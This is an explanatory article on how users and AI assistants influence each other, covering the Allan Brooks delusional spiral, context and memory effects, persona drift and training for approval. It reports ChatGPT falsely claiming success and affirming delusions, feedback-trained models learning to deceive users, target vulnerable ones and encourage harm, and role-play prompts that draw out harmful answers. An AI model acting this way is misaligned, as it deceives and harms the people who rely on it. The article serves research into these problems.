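# Mutual adaptation between users and conversational assistants

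## What is a mutual adaptation loop?

A mutual adaptation loop is a process in which two parties keep changing each other's behaviour, each responding to the changes in the other. Two people who talk for long enough naturally form one, and a person and an AI assistant can too. Here, an assistant is any conversational system built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it receives. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is the best known, and products sold as companions also count. The assistant's replies pick up the user's words, mood and views, the user reacts to those replies, and after some weeks both may write differently from how they did on the first day.

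Interest in the subject comes mostly from its bad outcomes. One is sycophancy, in which the assistant agrees with or affirms a user more than the facts or the case warrant. Another is dependence, which is continued or growing reliance on the assistant that its benefits do not explain. The most serious is a false belief that the user and assistant keep confirming to each other. A tight loop is not a disorder in itself. Two people who keep each other's emotions within a workable range, which psychologists call co-regulation, are also in one. Coupling is the neutral term for how strongly one party's state at one moment predicts the other's at the next.

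### Four paths in one conversation

On 6 May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and then asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The conversation lasted about three weeks and 300 hours. By the end Brooks believed he had found a new mathematics that could break the world's encryption, although he had asked more than 50 times whether any of it was real. The New York Times reporters Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman obtained the whole transcript and described it in an article that DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. In *Man vs. Machine*, Milton (2026) later dated many of the exchanges.

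*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four paths that influence can take in such a conversation, and the Brooks transcript contains an example of each.

The first path, which Mehta and colleagues call belief mirroring, runs from user to assistant. Early on, Brooks remarked that current mathematics looked like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who read the transcript, saw this as the turning point, when replies that had been fairly straightforward and accurate became flattering. Belief reinforcement runs from assistant to user. On 17 May ChatGPT wrote that surveillance by a national security agency was "now probable", and Brooks began to peek through his curtains before he went out.

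In the other two paths, which are easier to miss, each side influences itself. Brooks wrote to the National Security Agency, the Canadian police and dozens of researchers, and he added "independent cryptography researcher" to his public profile. Because he had publicly committed to the theory, he had more reason to keep believing it when almost nobody wrote back. Mehta and colleagues call this belief entrenchment. The assistant's version is self-consistency maintenance. ChatGPT at first wrote real programs to attack cryptographic puzzles, made little progress, and then falsely reported success. The false report stayed in the conversation, and ChatGPT built on it in later replies, reasoning that if encryption was broken, banks and governments were in danger and Brooks had to warn them. In the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues later studied, this last path had the most influence over time.

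The four labels were coined for delusional messages, but the scheme doesn't depend on delusion. The same paths can carry a turn of phrase, a gloomy mood or a political opinion.

### What the assistant works from, and on what timescale

A language model writes each reply from its context, the text available to it at that moment. The context includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's latest message. The model generates the reply a small piece at a time, and the finished reply becomes part of the context for the next turn. In *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, Yao (2026) uses this process to explain long-term drift. Yao argues that every reply contains guesses about what the user wants, and that because these guesses stay in the context, later replies rely more on them and less on the user's current message. Yao's argument is conceptual,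 without measurements, but the Brooks figures show how much text could carry such guesses. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million, so the assistant wrote over nine-tenths of the conversation.

In a small test, Hill and Freedman gave two other models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the transcript and asked for the next reply. Wherever the excerpt began, both models replied much as ChatGPT had. But when Brooks described his theory to Gemini in a new conversation, it put the chance of the theory being true near zero, and he stopped believing it. The article in DT Next attributes Gemini's answer to the fresh start. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Milton reports that Gemini had joined in the praise when Brooks consulted it earlier, and Brooks came to think that his first prompts had been leading.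 An empty context seems to help, but the user's opening question can still bias the answer.

Within a single conversation, the loop runs through the context and can complete a cycle in minutes. A second, slower loop runs through memory. A memory profile is a stored summary of the user that the product adds to the context of later conversations. Toner said of OpenAI's version, which lets ChatGPT recall information from earlier chats, that a fresh chat is "actually not fresh". The Times article dates that feature to February 2025 and Milton dates it to April, but both dates are before Brooks asked about pi. Brooks's messages changed the text in front of the model but not the model itself, so he was not training ChatGPT in the strict sense, although Milton writes that he was unwittingly training it to suit him.

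Training itself happens on the third timescale, over the months between one version of a model and the next. Part of it is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) explains that people rate a model's responses, and developers use the ratings to make well-rated kinds of reply more likely. If the raters like praise, the next version gives more of it, and its users then form their tastes and opinions while using a more flattering assistant. Users can also push models away from flattery. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that agreed with people so readily that they complained, and the company withdrew it.

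Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, calculate when this slowest loop would lock a group of users into a false belief. They assume that one model learns from many users while each user consults it. The users treat the model's answer as an independent opinion, but it already reflects their own earlier views, so they count those views twice. The model gives each user's belief a weight of λ1, and each user gives the model's belief a weight of λ2, where a weight of 1 means as much trust as in one's own belief. Lock-in occurs when the number of users times λ1 times λ2 exceeds 1. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough.

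That looks worryingly easy to satisfy, although the model leaves out fact-checking and anything an assistant learns from sources other than people. Qiu and colleagues themselves note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows.

### Averaging, and why it cannot escalate

How far should each side move? The simplest answer comes from models of opinion in groups that go back to the 1950s. Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017), in *Models of Social Influence*, trace them to one assumption: whenever two people interact, each shifts toward the other by a fixed fraction of the distance between them. For a user at position x and an assistant at position y, one round of conversation gives

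x' = x + a(y − x)

y' = y + b(x − y)

where a is the fraction by which the user yields and b the fraction by which the assistant yields. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the gap x − y shrinks by the factor (1 − a − b) each round. The sum bx + ay, meanwhile, never changes, because whatever the user's move takes from it the assistant's move puts back. Once the gap has closed, both sides must therefore stand at (b·x0 + a·y0)/(a + b), where x0 and y0 are the starting positions.

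Suppose the user starts at 8 on an opinion scale and the assistant at 2, and the assistant yields far more readily, with a = 0.02 and b = 0.3. At least the direction of this imbalance is realistic. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), people debated controversial topics with an assistant. Their opinions barely changed, while the assistant's stance changed considerably.

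| Round | User | Assistant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 7.88 | 3.80 | 4.08 |
| 2 | 7.80 | 5.02 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 7.68 | 6.81 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 7.63 | 7.51 | 0.13 |

Both end near 7.6. The assistant has moved fifteen times as far as the user because b is fifteen times a. This shrinking difference between the two sides is called convergence, and averaging can produce nothing else. The first equation is the same as x' = (1 − a)x + ay, a weighted average of x and y, and a weighted average always lies between the numbers being averaged. Neither side can therefore go above 8 or below 2.

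The result holds well beyond two parties. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, proved that repeated averaging on a connected network never increases the total disagreement between neighbours, however strongly the network favours contact between like-minded people. Flache and colleagues point out that people who cling to their first opinion may never reach agreement, but they still stay within the range of opinions the group started with.

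So an assistant that only averaged would have left Brooks slightly less convinced of his theory than he was on the first evening. Instead, he and the assistant both moved beyond where either began. This is called amplification, and it requires something in addition to averaging.

### Replies that overshoot

The obvious candidate is a reply that goes further than the user did. Brooks offered a passing thought about dimensions, and within 36 messages of his first question about pi ChatGPT wrote that he had "pierced the veil". Let x now stand for the strength of the user's conviction, with zero as neutral, and let the reply sit at g·x instead of at some position of the assistant's own. The user still moves a fraction a of the way toward it:

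x' = x + a(gx − x) = [1 + a(g − 1)]x

If g is 1, the assistant echoes the user exactly and the user's conviction doesn't change. If g is 1.2 and a is 0.1, each reply expresses 20% more conviction than the user has, the user moves a tenth of the way toward it, and the user's conviction grows by 2% a round, doubling in about 35 rounds. No single step would seem large to the user, which may be part of why users in such conversations find it hard to notice what is happening.

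Taken literally, the equation soon gives absurd results. The Brooks transcript contains more than 5,000 exchanges, and growth of 2% per round would multiply conviction by a number with more than forty digits over 5,000 rounds. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) limit this growth by including the user's own scepticism, which pulls belief back toward an even split and pulls harder the further belief is from it. The opposing force is the product of the echo gain, which is how strongly the assistant returns the user's current belief, and the flattery gain, which is how strongly the user responds to being flattered. Either side can therefore stop the loop by bringing its own factor close to zero.

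For a user with no prior leaning, the outcome depends on whether the product exceeds a threshold. If the strength of scepticism is set so that the threshold is 1, a passing suspicion fades when the product is 0.8. When the product is 1.2, the same suspicion grows until the user puts the odds at about three to one in favour of the false view, and it stays there. When the product is 2, the odds settle near nine to one. Ghosh and colleagues did not fit their model to real users. It gives a reason to expect sudden tipping, but it does not show where the tipping point lies for any particular person.

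The second ingredient can also come entirely from the user. Dandekar and colleagues modify the averaging rule so that people give extra weight to whatever agrees with them, which psychologists call biased assimilation. If someone who leans 60% toward a view consults a perfectly balanced source, a fairly strong bias (an exponent of 2 in their formula, with equal weight on self and source) moves them to about 62% after one step. They then keep drifting toward certainty, even though the source never changes its position.

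Amplification and convergence can also happen together. If a user goes from 8 to 9 while the assistant goes from 2 to 9, the gap closes, and a researcher who measured only the gap would record the same success as in the averaging case.

### What resembles a loop without being one

The balanced source already shows that a user can escalate without a loop. One-way influence can also produce convergence. In the averaging model, the gap closes even if only the assistant moves (a = 0) or only the user does (b = 0). Du, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, argue that sycophancy is overwhelmingly one-way because users have nothing to gain by flattering a machine. That is probably right about flattery, but it does not rule out a loop, because praise can steer users even if they don't return it.

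*An Echo Chamber of One* contrasts assistants with social media feeds, whose relationship with users it describes as "largely unidirectional". But feeds also change with what users click on. A clearer difference is that an assistant responds directly to what the user has just written.

A loop is harder to identify when the user might have been changing anyway. Mehta and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They point out that radio and television have long given delusions their content without necessarily causing them, and that a person who was already becoming delusional might have continued to do so whatever the assistant wrote. Brooks's case doesn't settle whether the assistant caused the change. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his chat saw signs of a manic episode and thought his cannabis use was significant, while his own therapist did not consider him psychotic.

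In the logs that Mehta and colleagues examined, the assistant's past messages help predict the user's next message, even after accounting for the user's own past messages. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it doesn't prove that the assistant's messages influence the user's, because something else, such as a week of poor sleep, could affect both. An experiment would be better evidence, but nobody can ethically assign people to an assistant that encourages delusions.

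Finally, people choose their assistants and leave the ones that do not suit them. Yao includes this departure in the mechanism. Some users leave because they find that the replies misread them, and those who stay continue to shape the assistant with their feedback. Suppose that half of 100 new users already share the assistant's outlook and the other half quit within a month. Agreement among active users rises from 50% to 100%, although no person or reply has changed. Chat logs from long-term users would include only the 50 who stayed.

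## Why does an assistant move toward its user?

In Jiang and colleagues' debates, people mostly kept their positions and the assistant moved toward them. An assistant can do this on any of the loop's three timescales: within a conversation, through memory, or from one trained version to the next.

### Ten rounds of argument

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the fastest of these changes in three stages. The researchers asked a model a question with nothing else in its context, gave it a task that filled the context with text, and then asked the same question again. Some questions asked which of two opposing statements the model supported, and the researchers call its answer a "stated belief". Others asked it to do a job with software tools, where its choice of tool implied a position, much as choosing a vegan restaurant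 suggests support for veganism. They call the choice of tool "behaviour".

In the debate task, two models from different companies argued for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and about requests that one of them would answer and the other would refuse as unsafe. In the reading task, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, some conservative and some progressive, and then answered 51 survey questions about topics such as gun control and abortion. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

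| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated belief | Reading: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |

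GPT-5 switched sides on more than half the questions. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, it moved 29 points on average, while Claude Sonnet 4 moved 19. GPT-5 changed even more of its stated beliefs, 72.7%, when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts instead of debating it openly. Claude's lower figure is partly due to the choice of questions, because Claude often refused the unsafe requests and its refusals tended to persuade the other model.

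A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions by chance, so some of these changes must be noise. A fourth task provides a rough check on how much. The models did their own web research on the same political topics, so they saw short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated beliefs on the survey questions after this research, compared with 13.5% after reading whole books. For that model at least, noise can't account for much of the reading effect.

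Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the persuasion from two rounds to ten, using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. On this evidence, a user who checks for drift by asking an assistant what it thinks could miss later changes in its behaviour.

It is less clear which features of a text cause the shift. Geng and colleagues tested whether the model picks up facts and arguments about the topic in question by blanking out the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. With the 200 closest sentences missing from conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers on a selected set of topics. With progressive texts it changed 53%, and across the whole test blanking had no consistent effect. Geng and colleagues conclude that the general slant of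 a long text matters more than any particular passage in it. If that is right, a user might shift an assistant's answer on a subject the two have never discussed.

The study's main weakness as evidence about users is that the partner was another language model. Few people would argue a moral dilemma for ten rounds in well-organised paragraphs, and a model may be unusually easily swayed by another model's prose. On the other hand, ten rounds is short compared with the more than 5,000 exchanges Allan Brooks had with ChatGPT. Geng and colleagues also asked their final questions straight after the task, so nobody knows how long the shifts would have lasted.

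### Conversations that loosen the default persona

Debate puts pressure on a model's opinions, but some conversations appear to weaken something more basic, the character the model plays. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that character inside three models whose internal workings researchers can examine: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each one. They then subtracted the average for all the roles from the average for the model's ordinary, helpful persona. The result is a direction in the space of activations. The further a reply lies along this direction, the more closely the model is keeping to its default persona.

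Lu and colleagues used this measure to track simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, in which a second model played the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The model stayed close to its default when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away when the user talked through emotional troubles as if in therapy or pressed the model about its own nature and awareness. The pattern held for all three models tested and all three models that played the user. They also looked at single messages and found that requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near its default persona. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests to write in a particular voice moved it away.

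A model can move far from its default persona without moving toward the user, as when it plays a pirate. In the case studies, though, the two happened together. One simulated user became more and more certain of having discovered a new theory of machine consciousness, and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen had hedged at first, but by then it was far from its default, and it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In a separate test of 2,750 opening turns, Qwen gave harmful answers to the next question more often when its first reply was further from the default, though the correlation was only moderate (between 0.39 and 0.52).

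The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The model therefore stays away from its default mostly because the user keeps sending messages that move it there, and a change of subject can bring it back. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice until a run of ordinary how-to questions returned it to the normal range. It then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated trials.

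This seems to conflict with the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, where the assistant's own earlier messages had the most influence over time. The two findings are probably about different things, since a persona can revert within a few turns, while a false claim stays in the context for the rest of the conversation. Brooks's conversation also ran for weeks, while these conversations ended after 15 turns.

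Lu and colleagues then tried to stop the movement directly, with a method they call activation capping. If h stands for the activations at one layer, v for the direction of the axis and τ for a floor, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the reading on the gauge. The minimum is zero when the reading is above the floor, so the rule changes nothing until the reading falls below it, and then adds back the shortfall. The researchers set the floor at about the model's usual reading and applied the rule at several layers together. On a set of prompts that use role-play to get harmful answers, capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

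The evidence that capping reduces drift in ordinary conversation comes from a handful of replays. With capping, Qwen no longer endorsed the theory of consciousness. In another conversation, Llama had encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped version identified them as signs of serious distress. These results are encouraging, but each replay reused the original user's messages word for word. A real user would have been responding to different replies, so the test doesn't show how the user's messages would have changed. None of the three models was at the frontier even when the work appeared.

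### What the product remembers

Closing a conversation removes most of the context, but a memory profile carries part of it into the next one. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of such context using real people's conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a GPT 4.1 Mini chatbot their everyday questions in one long conversation. They averaged 90 queries each, on topics such as coursework, recipes, travel and health. Jain and colleagues then gave these conversations to several models as context and asked new questions.

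They distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive approval of the user. To measure it, they took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the poster had behaved badly. They rewrote the stories so that any student might have asked about them. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done something wrong. Another model judged the replies, and it agreed with the majority of three human raters about four times in five.

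Each model answered with an empty context, with a participant's real conversation, and with a memory profile that a model had condensed from that conversation. The first column of figures gives the share of sycophantic replies, and the other two give the change in percentage points.

| Model | Empty context | Real conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
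| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault in about three-quarters of cases, up from about three in ten. The profile summarised a conversation that had much less effect when the model read it in full, so the amount of information about the user can't explain the increase. Jain and colleagues suspect the prompt they supplied with the profile, which told the model to personalise its answer. A model may take "personalise" to mean "approve". Their design does not separate the effect of the profile from that of the prompt, and the two call for different remedies.

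Some models became more agreeable even when the added text had nothing to do with the user. Jain and colleagues filled the context with unrelated machine-written conversations of the same length, and agreement sycophancy rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Jain told MIT News that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. The Llama result deserves some caution because that model produced gibberish in many of the long contexts, which the researchers had to exclude.

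Perspective sycophancy, the other kind, is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. In the test, the model explained a possible government policy on each of ten subjects, such as immigration or taxes, and participants rated how close each explanation came to their own politics. Having the conversation in context made no reliable difference on average. But when participants rated the model's guess about their politics as very accurate, the explanations came a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale than when the model had been unable to guess.

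Approval, by contrast, did not depend on how accurately the model had inferred the participant's personality. That makes sense, because an assistant can tell anyone that they did nothing wrong, but it needs information about a person's opinions to echo them. Two weeks of mostly practical questions often provided enough information to infer those opinions. GPT 4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of participants at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%.

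Later work mostly supports the result on memory. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) used invented users who voiced a misconception in earlier sessions, and compared models that read the old chats in full with models that relied on a memory system. Across three memory systems and five models, the memory systems produced more sycophancy, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts from the chats. A plausible guess is that extraction keeps what the user believes and drops the discussion around it, including any doubts the assistant raised. *PersistBench* (2026) instead took the memories away. Sycophancy fell substantially in all five models tested, but about 30% of replies still failed. The model that graded those replies could see the memories, so it may have marked some replies as pandering to beliefs the assistant had never seen.

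None of this means that an assistant should forget its users. *PersistBench* and *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) both treat the problem as choosing when a memory applies, and *MemSyco-Bench* tests whether an assistant can ignore, limit, update or use a stored memory as the case requires. The assistant's role matters too. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine leading models on advice, moral judgment and debate. Personal details reliably made the models more emotionally aligned with the user, but the effect on their independence of judgment varied with their role.

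### How approval turns into agreement

Memory and context can only bring out a tendency that the model already has, and much of that tendency comes from training. People's ratings are only one part of that training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a set of reward signals that score each response for correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users like it, among other things.

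Training a model on scores that depend on people's approval makes it more likely to agree with its user, because people like to be agreed with. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which people preferred flattering models even when the advice was bad. The model learns a readiness to agree from this training, but the particular opinions it agrees with come from the context.

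Whether candour survives depends on how the developer weighs the signals. Take some invented numbers. On the main signal, which rewards things like accuracy, a candid reply beats an agreeable one by 4 points, and among users the agreeable reply wins by 3. If the main signal has a share w of the total weight, training favours candour as long as

4w > 3(1 − w)

which means that w must be above roughly 43%. With the weight split evenly, candour wins. Now suppose that a year of agreeable replies doubles the users' taste for agreement, from 3 points to 6. The condition becomes 4w > 6(1 − w), so w must be above 60%, and the same even split now rewards agreement. The developer has changed nothing. The users have changed, partly because of the assistant, and so have their ratings.

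Nobody has shown that users' tastes shift by anything like this amount, but a simulation shows that training can teach a model to change its users when doing so raises its ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers wrote the scenario so that a user who goes ahead enjoys it and then rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of its users went ahead.

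The model's behavior was more direct in the other scenarios. It learned to agree strongly with any political view, however extreme, and to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted that encouragement. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in that setting vulnerable, describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to identify them from cues in the context, and it behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy.

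This result may not fully apply to real people, because the users in the experiment were programs. The researchers decided what would please them, and the cues to their vulnerability were probably more obvious than in real life. Williams and colleagues concede that such feedback is unrealistic for most people, but argue that a small minority is enough to produce the effect. That seems fair, but the experiment also used ratings with nothing to counterbalance them, which is equivalent to setting w to zero in the invented example above. Commercial developers combine ratings with other signals.

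### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later a milder version of the problem reached the public. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effects. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI, the withdrawn model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

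The company published two explanations. The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, on 2 May, listed several changes combined in the update, each of which had looked like an improvement when tested alone. They included better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

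As in the invented example, w fell below the line. But OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed. The company was even more cautious about memory. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The results that Jain and colleagues reported later that year suggest that memory's effect deserved further study.

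OpenAI released the model after its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but a small number of users liked it in a trial, and the company sided with the users. The trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which is much the same kind of evidence that had skewed the training. If people enjoy being agreed with, testing whether they enjoy the model will not reveal that it agrees too much.

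This update can't account for every story of ChatGPT flattering users that spring. Brooks asked his question about pi on 6 May, about a week after OpenAI had restored the older version.

### Training for warmth

Developers train models to sound kind as well as to win approval, and Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) show in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that training for a kind manner can be enough to produce agreement. They had a model rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten replies. The training used no user ratings, and the data contained no instructions to be less accurate.

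The warm models nevertheless made more mistakes than the originals. Their error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher across tests of general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The gap grew to 11 points when the user added a wrong belief to the question, for instance by asking for the capital of France and suggesting London. It was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, even without a wrong belief, which is a concern because people turn to these products when they are low. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

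Any further training can damage a model, so as a control Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. Nearly all the warm models also scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. Giving models a standing instruction to be warm, without further training, had an effect similar to that of warmth training, but smaller and less consistent.

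They favour the explanation that models learn this from how people write. In human conversation, warmth often goes along with softened truths and white lies, so a model that learns to be warm may also learn to be less truthful. They also suggest that raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training. Either way, the tests found this tendency in answers to single questions, and it would be present from the first message of a long conversation. They did not measure its cumulative effect after a month of sad messages.

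### Whether newer models drift less

Assistants probably agree with users less in their first replies than GPT-4o did at its worst, but this agreement has not gone away, and replies still get worse as a conversation continues. It helps to consider first replies and later decline separately because most tests measure only agreement in the first reply.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) provides the broadest comparison of first replies, covering the models behind the main consumer products as of September 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. It gives each model people's decisions and the way they were leaning, then counts the considerations for and against in the reply. Every model offered more support than opposition. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and newer releases showed no trend toward more sycophancy. By contrast, Губайловский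 reports in a Russian news article, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, that Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models over the years and found that nearly half had disappeared but three had grown, including a tendency to agree with users. The two studies may be counting different behaviour, and the first seems the better guide to recent products because it tested them directly.

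There is less evidence on whole conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT through its chat interface and found that GPT-5 pushed back more and flattered less than GPT-4o, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn. In tests through the API, the August version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, and the October version showed roughly the reverse. Findings about one version of "GPT-5" may therefore not apply to another, and a user who kept talking to it through that autumn was talking to a partner whose behaviour changed.

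*FIGS* (2026), the most recent test of long conversations, put eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, through 390 conversations designed to draw out sycophancy. It found that 94% of all failures and 99% of the most severe ones came after the first reply. Chance explains part of this, since in a ten-turn conversation 90% of randomly scattered failures would come after the first reply. The 99% figure is harder to explain by chance, and it suggests that a single-turn test would miss nearly all of the most severe failures.

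*FIGS* also shows why developers can't simply remove the tendency through training or instructions. It includes 110 conversations in which the user deserves some validation. Grok 4.6, which had the lowest rate of sycophancy, wrongly withheld validation most often, in 26% of these conversations. An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight models worse on them, and raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate from 5.5% to 41.8%.

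## Do users and assistants copy each other's language and emotional tone?

Users and assistants copy each other's language, but assistants do it more. In real ChatGPT conversations, the assistant picks up the user's style at about twice the rate at which the user picks up the assistant's. For nouns, the assistant's rate is about three times the user's. Users copy ChatGPT roughly as much as people copy one another.

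Linguists call this adjustment accommodation and explain it in two main ways. In communication accommodation theory, which Howard Giles and colleagues developed, people adjust for social reasons, sounding more like those they want to be close to and sometimes less like those they don't. In Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod's interactive alignment model, the adjustment is largely automatic, because people find it easier to produce a word or sentence pattern they have just heard. A chatbot has no social motives of its own, but its words can still prime a user's next message.

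*A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) describes an older experiment in which people reused a computer's words more when its start-up screen presented it as a basic system than when it seemed advanced, apparently to make sure it would understand them. Few people would feel that need with a current assistant, so it wasn't obvious that users would adapt to one at all.

### How to score copying

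Researchers often measure accommodation with function words, such as pronouns, articles, prepositions and negations. People choose these mostly without thinking, and they depend less on the topic than nouns do. For any such feature, the convergence score is

P(reply has the feature, given that the message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

Suppose that a user and an assistant have 100 exchanges. The user's message contains a negation, such as "not" or "never", in 40 of them. The assistant's reply contains one in 50 exchanges, including 28 of those 40. The probability of a negation in the reply is therefore 0.70 (28/40) when the user's message contains one and 0.50 overall, so the assistant's score is the difference, 0.20. A score of zero would mean that the user's negations made no difference to the reply, and a negative score would mean that the assistant used negations less often when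 the user had used one. To score the user, the researcher treats the assistant's messages as the prompts and the user's next messages as the replies. Scoring each side separately shows which side had adapted, which a simple measure of similarity would not.

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) applied this score to WildChat, a set of about a million conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share. The sample included up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages: English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Turkish. For comparison, Blevins scored two sets of English conversations between people. DailyDialog contains everyday conversations, and the Ubuntu corpus contains online chats in which one person helps another with a computer problem. The table gives the English results.

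| Who is replying | Function words (average) | Negations only | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to a user | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| User, to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| Person, in everyday dialogue | 0.036 | −0.005 | 0.132 |
| Person asking for Ubuntu help | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.104 |
| Person giving Ubuntu help | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.103 |

The noun score of 0.442 means that ChatGPT's reply is 44 percentage points more likely than usual to contain one of the 100 nouns tested when the user's message contains that noun. ChatGPT scored higher than users in all eight languages. Its average for function words ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian, while users' averages ranged from 0.016 in Chinese to 0.052 in Italian.

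Some of the noun score has little to do with style. Where the language resources allowed it, Blevins kept only nouns with at least one synonym, so that each would represent a choice. But the English list includes "code", "file" and "function", and an assistant that answers a question about a file can hardly avoid the word. The difference in roles, with one side asking and the other answering, probably doesn't explain the whole imbalance, because in the Ubuntu chats the helper copied the asker no more than the asker copied the helper.

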